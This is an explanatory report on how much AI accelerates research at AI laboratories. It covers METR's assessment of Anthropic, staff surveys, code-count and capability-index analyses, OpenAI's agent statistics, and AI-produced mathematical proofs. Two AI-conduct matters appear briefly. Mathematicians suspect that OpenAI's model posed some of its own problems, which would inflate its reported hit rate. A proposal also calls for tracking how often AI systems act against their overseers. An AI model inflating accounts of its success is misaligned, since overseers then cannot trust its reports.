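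METR has several reasons to suspect that these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

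AI companies have reported much larger numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic put its staff's productivity uplift at about four times, based on a Slack poll of 130 people, in the document accompanying its model Claude Mythos Preview. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an uplift of about twelve times, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. Taken literally, this means an employee does in a month what would take a year without AI.

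METR saw these polls during its autumn assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR did so because staff had answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the company. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

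The increase from six to twelve may be more informative than either number. If staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true uplift also doubled. But the exaggeration probably grows as agents improve, because staff give them more work that nobody would have done by hand.

Staff may also mean different things by a number like four. Ryan Greenblatt set out several possibilities in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Staff could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is the speed measure that the academic's website inflates. They could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt calls serial acceleration. Or they could mean that it is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is parallel acceleration.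 A company would gain less from having four times as many employees than from having employees who are four times as fast, because some work can't be divided and extra people have to coordinate.

OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, avoiding the word "productivity". The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of their team's staff. The survey had 101 respondents, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

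The answer about staff gives a rough estimate of parallel acceleration. If 60 people with agents are as good as 100 without them, agents multiply the workforce by 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. People who believed that agents made them twelve times as productive should have been willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues, or 92% of the team. The two polls come from different companies, and nobody at OpenAI had to lose a colleague. Even so, the gap suggests that people give much smaller numbers when they have to compare AI with something they would miss.

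### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer uplift from a count of merged code instead of an opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the people who contribute code at Anthropic merged (added to the company's shared programs) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up only their coding.

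The simplest calculation is Amdahl's law. If coding is half the job and becomes eight times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.5625 of the time it did before, so researchers work 1 ÷ 0.5625 = 1.78 times as fast. This assumes that every result needs coding and other work in the same proportions. The amount of code can then also rise only 1.78-fold, because researchers spend most of the time they save on the other half of the job. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise is therefore impossible under fixed proportions, provided that the new code is as useful as the old.

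Kwa instead uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Extra code always helps in this formula, but by less and less, because each doubling of code raises output by 41% and takes twice as much new code as the doubling before. This is somewhat plausible for research, since a team that can program an experiment in minutes may try five versions of an idea when it once would have spent a day working out which was best.

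Nobody knows how easily code replaces other research work. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and higher when the two kinds of work are nearly interchangeable. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would imply at different values:

| Elasticity | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
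|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made them much faster at it for them to produce eight times as much code. A modest speedup is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then code almost all day. Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding, which rules out elasticities below 0.5.

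This stability is partly luck, because it holds only for increases in code of around 7.4-fold (e²). For a thirtyfold increase, the same equations give an uplift of about 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. If Anthropic's code output keeps growing, Kwa's method will become less reliable.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. Kwa chose this share because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

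Another objection is that agents may use more lines of code than a person would for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers allowed to use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Correcting for this alone lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, and correcting for the extra lines as well lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

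Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa reports that people at METR now redo a project's whole statistical analysis to check a single number. Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. The formulas don't account for this second possibility, since Kwa assumes that people divide their time to produce the most research.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. Within two quarters, it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level. Later models are not much wordier than their predecessors, so wordiness can't explain most of that rise. AI may also help with work other than coding, and a speedup of just 1.3 there would raise the Cobb-Douglas figure from 2.83 to 3.22.

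Nate Rush, a researcher on the 2025 trial, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic may have only about 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which employees count as contributors.

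People who think research needs code and thought in fixed proportions can use Kwa's reasoning to argue against the conclusion. They would say that useful code could at most have doubled, so most of the new code contributes nothing. The line count is consistent with both views. Anthropic could partly settle the question by sampling old and new code and measuring how much of each it could delete without losing anything. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

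### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up researchers overstates how much it speeds up their company's progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour in research, which also depends on computing power for experiments. The better methods that research produces are only one source of progress, since companies also improve their models by training them with more computing power and data.

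Greenblatt put numbers on this chain to test Anthropic's fourfold figure. The formula is again of the Cobb-Douglas type:

speed of AI research = (serial acceleration of staff)^0.55 × (growth factor of computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff become four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. Overall progress would be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75, times as fast.

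A company whose models improved at that pace would soon be well ahead of its earlier trend. Greenblatt would also have expected AI to automate coding completely in about 1.3 years instead of four. Redwood Research therefore considered a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. Greenblatt's own guess was an acceleration of about 1.55 times, which would make overall progress 1.18 times as fast by the same formula.

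Anthropic had not said that its progress was close to doubling. It wrote that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only 5.3. A fortyfold uplift would only double the pace of progress if the exponent on labour were about 0.25 instead of 0.55. That is below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Greenblatt finds at least somewhat plausible, so Anthropic was either giving labour very little weight or not using "uplift" to mean serial acceleration.

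That uncertainty about the exponent also weakens Greenblatt's argument. If the exponent is 0.3, making staff four times as fast makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which outsiders could easily miss over a few months. If it is 0.7, the same change in staff speed more than doubles the pace of overall progress.

Even if staff answered the poll accurately, the company may also not be moving four times as fast. If everyone's tasks go four times as fast but every project still waits for the same approval or the same cluster of chips, the company gains much less. Managers can move people and money to a bottleneck, but this takes time, and some bottlenecks can't be fixed with either. One likely bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is choosing goals. Claude remains much weaker at this, although it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified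 experiment.

Kwa thinks the high and low figures mostly measure different things. By Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes research only 1.77 times as fast, even before accounting for larger training runs. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace. OpenAI's trade-off survey also fits a modest figure. By the same formula, losing 40% of staff slows research to 76% of its former speed, and losing 30% of computing power slows it to 85%, so the researchers' answers imply that they thought agents multiplied their research output by about 1.2 to 1.3.

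Later evidence is closer to the higher estimates. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the change. Anthropic's staff were using much better models by then, so this doesn't show that the April poll was right. The October polls are still hard to believe, because by Greenblatt's formula a twelvefold acceleration of staff would make progress almost three times as fast, at the very top of METR's range.

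## The pace of progress at a whole laboratory

Estimates of uplift start with individual researchers, and extending them to a whole laboratory requires a series of assumptions. Measuring the laboratory's results directly avoids most of them. If AI does useful research at an AI laboratory, the laboratory's models should improve faster than its computing power, staff and data can explain.

Economists do something similar for whole countries. They calculate how much growth comes from extra workers and machines and credit the rest to better technology, though in practice the rest includes the effects of everything they haven't measured. Crediting a laboratory's unexplained progress to AI has the same weakness, because other things could also have caused it.

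Measuring results has the advantage of excluding wasted work. Code that nobody needs raises a count of code, but it doesn't make the next model any better. Measuring results also captures gains made while people still lead the research. In May, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic's assessment of its own risks missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

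### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, records of computing power, counts of code, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

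METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

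METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the extra progress rather than all progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and the causes add up, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. With the same 80% share, the ends of METR's range give factors of 1.2 and 2.1.

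*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

The estimates vary partly because someone has to choose when the acceleration began. The usual method is to fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's results from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Moving the break by one release more than doubled the factor because so few models came after it.

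METR had more models to work with, including three unreleased ones that The Indian Express lists by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. They make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, which Mowshowitz points out someone could argue from the public models alone. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5. However, nobody outside Anthropic can retest the unreleased models.

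METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in the real world. But METR may have overestimated the acceleration because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because it gave too little weight to causes other than AI. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

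### What Anthropic left out

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and which conclusions depended on the missing material, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw it all might not reach the same view.

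Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defends the removals in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That motive is reasonable, but it means the best evidence on this question is likely to stay secret while it is still useful.

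Anthropic had reasons to prefer both higher and lower numbers. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like a fast pace of progress, but its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of that pace. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

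*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote about this threshold in the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was technically correct but less informative than "about two" would have been.

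METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it might "imminently" reach the doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence, thinks Anthropic already has.

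METR has some independence from the company. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress depends on computing power. They changed their minds after seeing the data, which makes their conclusion more persuasive than if they had expected it all along.

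### Points without equal units

Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection in August 2026, before METR's assessment. Lewis argued that scales of AI capability lack equal units, so a finding that progress is "twice as fast" may be an artefact of the scale. Nobody can compare two gains in capability directly to check that they are equally large, as one can with two centimetres on a ruler.

The objection applies directly to the AECI. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, describes how Anthropic built it from the results of about 300 models on hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The method, called item response theory, comes from school examinations. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumes a relationship of this kind:

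expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The number *a* sets how steeply scores on a test rise with capability. If *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a test with a difficulty of 150, and a model with a capability of 160 should score 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known results. Each model need not have taken every test, so the method can compare models that have few tests in common.

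Multiplying every capability by ten would not affect the claim of a doubling, since the old and new rates would both be ten times as large. But stretching the scale unevenly would change the result. Suppose a laboratory's best model scores 120 one year, 135 the next and 165 the year after, so its yearly gain doubles from 15 to 30. Someone could relabel the three capabilities 1, 2 and 3 and change the shape of the curve to match. The new scale would predict the same test results, but progress on it would be steady. The test results determine which model is better, but the size of the gap between two models depends partly on the curve that the designers chose.

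Lewis's point is therefore logically correct, and "1.9 times" is less exact than it looks. Comparing companies is still one way to check whether an uneven scale explains the apparent speedup. If points are easier to gain above a certain level, every company should seem to speed up when its models reach that level. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which suggests that those companies did not speed up as much as Anthropic.

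Another check is to compare points with a measure in other units. Naam repeats a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If the rule also held for the AECI, going from 15 to 29 points a year would mean doubling the time horizon about every two months instead of every four. This conversion doesn't solve the problem, though, because equal ratios of time horizon don't represent equal amounts of progress either.

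### Prediction error as a measure

Pretraining loss has more natural units. Before developers train a language model to answer questions or use tools, they train it to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log₂(probability the model gave to the piece that came next)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 25% has a loss of 2 bits, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 1 bit. When a computer uses the model to compress text, cutting the loss by 0.1 bits saves the same amount of storage whatever the starting loss.

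In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict its own code. METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. They have roughly this form:

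loss = floor + A ÷ (computing power)^α

The loss has a floor because no model could predict all of the text. As the loss approaches this floor, each further tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less.

Lewis's objection is much weaker here, because an acceleration this large shows up on any ordinary scale. Suppose a company's loss falls from 1.00 to 0.96 bits over four years, then to 0.89 in the fifth, and cannot go below 0.80. Perplexity, another common measure, is 2 raised to the power of the loss.

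| Scale | Average yearly fall, years 1–4 | Fall in year 5 | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.010 | 0.070 | 7.0 |
| Perplexity | 0.014 | 0.092 | 6.7 |
| Distance above the floor | 5.4% | 44% | 8.1 |

These numbers would show steady progress only on a very strange scale. But a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that the models are becoming useful seven times as fast. A model may become far more useful by learning to follow the logic of code than by learning how programmers lay it out, even if both save the same number of bits. If the test includes code that AI systems wrote, newer models may also predict it better for that reason alone.

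The record also doesn't include the reason the loss fell. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which implies that AI's largest contribution is still to come. Most of the improvement in 2026 may have come from people.

### OpenAI's agents and OpenAI's progress

OpenAI has published more about its use of AI than Anthropic. In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building training environments for models and 25% for writing the software that serves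 models to users.

This variation makes the overall increase hard to interpret, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. If agents always succeeded at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of programming tasks, and monitoring grew from 5% of their work in March to 43% in October, their overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The real agents did improve, but the doubling doesn't measure how much. Staff may also have given them harder tasks as they got better, which would hide some of the improvement.

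Success on delegated tasks also falls short of progress in research. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. When OpenAI asked its specialists who had come up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they mostly credited people. The researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on pretraining said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

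OpenAI's version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which is far from double, and the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable.

This looks like evidence against a large acceleration, but an average over more than a year can hide a recent one. Twelve months at 14 points a year followed by three at 28 would average 16.8 points a year. OpenAI's figure therefore rules out a pace that doubled in August 2025 and stayed at that level, but not one that doubled in August 2026.

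### The case for crediting AI

METR had some direct evidence that AI was responsible, including interviews and records of what agents had done. Much of the public case, however, works by elimination:

1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.
2. Faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this.
3. No other change was large enough to cause it.
4. AI therefore caused most of it.

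The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, although exactly how much is uncertain. METR also says it is confident that Anthropic kept adding computing power for training throughout, but no faster than before. The added computing power can therefore explain why Anthropic's models kept improving, but not why they began to improve faster.

Besides training, however, a laboratory also pays for staff, data, and computing power for experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain a large part of the speedup by faster growth in spending and other inputs, though they do not settle what share came from AI.

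The economists and METR could both be right, because agents cost money, and a laboratory that spends more on them can progress faster without becoming more productive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000. If a laboratory pays a researcher $1,200 for an eight-hour day, which is METR's rate of $150 an hour, and adds $2,400 of agents, its spending triples. If its progress doubles as a result, both AI and higher spending explain the doubling, but research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by a third. Leading researchers earn far more than $1,200 a day and agents cost OpenAI less than its list price, so the real fall would be smaller, and productivity may even have risen.

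The claim that nothing else was large enough is the hardest to defend, because a similar acceleration happened recently without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Around then, companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

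Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that the present acceleration may be temporary for a related reason. Companies may be expanding methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low base. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on a new method can easily increase that amount tenfold. Once the method takes half the budget, another tenfold increase would require a budget five times as large. Progress would therefore be fast at first and then slow down, whether or not AI did any of the research.

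METR's baseline partly answers this objection because it begins in March 2024 and so already includes nearly all the faster growth that Epoch AI found. Anthropic's doubling comes on top of that. But Epoch AI measured the best models from any company, and Anthropic was not always in the lead. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work, which is easier than finding new ones. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models fits this explanation.

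Another possibility is that companies have become better at training models for the kind of task in the index. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three measures speed up around the arrival of reasoning models, but an index based on the WeirdML V2 test does not. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If the same is true of much ordinary research, the AECI exaggerates how fast models are improving at it.

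The timing suggests that AI contributed more to the later part of the acceleration than to its beginning. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Those other causes should have faded by October 2026, because a company can only catch up once and the gains from a new training method usually shrink. Progress stayed fast, while the use of agents kept rising. At OpenAI, agent use rose from half a working day per researcher each day to 5.7 working days. METR's employees heard in interviews that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions. This is roughly what one would expect from agents that are good at experiments but poor at choosing them.

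The public evidence supports the view that AI is an important cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but readers have to take a figure as exact as 80% largely on trust. Anthropic could test the claim more directly by giving its newest internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others. It could then compare how quickly teams improved the efficiency of their own part of the training, since progress on a whole model would be too slow and too widely shared for such a test.

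### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Faster research doesn't make training runs grow any faster, so methods have to improve at more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. If they provide two thirds of normal progress, as Greenblatt assumed, the required factor x is:

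⅓ + ⅔ × x = 2, so x = 2.5

If methods provide only half of normal progress, x is 3. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3, because the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the rate at which researchers find new methods rises with the square root of labour. Raising that rate by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace after months of fast progress takes even more labour. Cotra's final estimate is a serial acceleration of about 10, with a wide margin of error.

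The staff polls, which gave a speedup of about twelve times, are easier to believe once the calculation accounts for research getting harder. A twelvefold speedup of staff may then only double the company's pace, rather than almost triple it as in Greenblatt's simpler formula.

The same reasoning can count against METR's conclusion, however. Someone who can't believe that AI makes researchers ten times as fast should doubt that it doubled Anthropic's pace. Kwa used code counts to estimate an uplift of 2.5, which would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. That is still within METR's range and equals the estimate that includes other companies' models. But Kwa's data came from the second quarter, and Anthropic has since had at least three stronger models to work with.

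### Disclosure and forecasts

Outsiders could check such claims better if laboratories regularly published the same measurements. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues ask companies to track, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing power instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems act against the people overseeing them. A capability index measures none of these. If AI is replacing human labour, spending should shift from salaries to computing, and researchers should spend less time on the tasks that agents do well and more on those they do badly.

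OpenAI's November report covers the first two, with figures for spending on agents relative to labour costs and for how researchers use their time. OpenAI has also called on other laboratories to publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired more people for this work. Chan and colleagues want such figures because AI could speed up the development of more capable models more than it speeds up safety research.

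In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave the estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as their main reason for expecting faster progress. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

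Present acceleration matters so much to these forecasts because it may lead to further acceleration. Better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But each new idea takes more work than the one before, and the pace settles down if that work grows faster than AI's ability to do it. METR saw no major bottleneck in methods, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the conclusion.

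The forecast depends on the same disputed steps as METR's attribution. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its acceleration is a poor starting point for predicting the next one. The forecast is also not independent evidence that AI is speeding up research, because Lifland and colleagues used an estimate of that speedup to make it.

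## Solved problems in mathematics and computer science

Open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science test research ability more directly than staff polls, code counts or capability indices do. Each problem predates the AI system's attempt, experts have usually failed to solve it, and a specialist can check a proof without trusting its author. Few discoveries in other fields have all these advantages.

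Computers now do much of the checking of mathematical proofs. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written as code, usually in the language Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests each step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

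The kernel confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it, so people still have to check that this is the statement they care about. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

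Even when a problem has an official description, people can accept the code of a proof and still dispute whether it solves the problem. In October an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a mathematical sense. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties.

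### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to problems or progress on them, grouped into 372 "families", each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI mostly used a single prompt, which told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. The results covered 90 of the 500 problems on one ranking of the most important in mathematics. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems.

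The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch reported. At the time of release, only 127 of the solved problems came with checkable code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). By November, about 45% of the papers included such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the remaining proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious.

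The natural summary of such a release is the hit rate, the share of attempted problems that the model solved:

hit rate = 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

Counting only the 127 problems with checkable code at release reduces the figure to about 3%. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only results it judged significant, so the model may have solved more problems than it was credited with.

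A more serious doubt is that the model may have posed some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians suspect this because those problems were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. A model that first finds statements it can prove and then presents them as problems could achieve any success rate. This doubt doesn't apply to the famous problems in the release, which mathematicians had stated decades earlier.

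The hit rate also leaves out how much computing the results took. OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If that average covers only the successes, and each of the 4,000 attempts took as long, the total was 12,000 hours for 372 results, or about 32 hours each. That would still be very little computing per result, but about ten times OpenAI's figure.

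Difficulty matters even more, since solving 9% of the questions that have defeated a whole field is a greater achievement than solving the same share of those in a graduate student's notebook. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed on, which would show whether the model fails mainly on the hardest ones or in particular areas. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, read 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

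There is also no human hit rate to compare with the 9%. Mathematicians rarely record the problems they give up on, and they choose problems they think they can solve. Someone who solves half of ten carefully chosen problems isn't necessarily better than a model that solves a tenth of 4,000 problems from every branch of mathematics. A hit rate is much less useful for comparing a model with people than for comparing two models on the same problems.

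### Novelty

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

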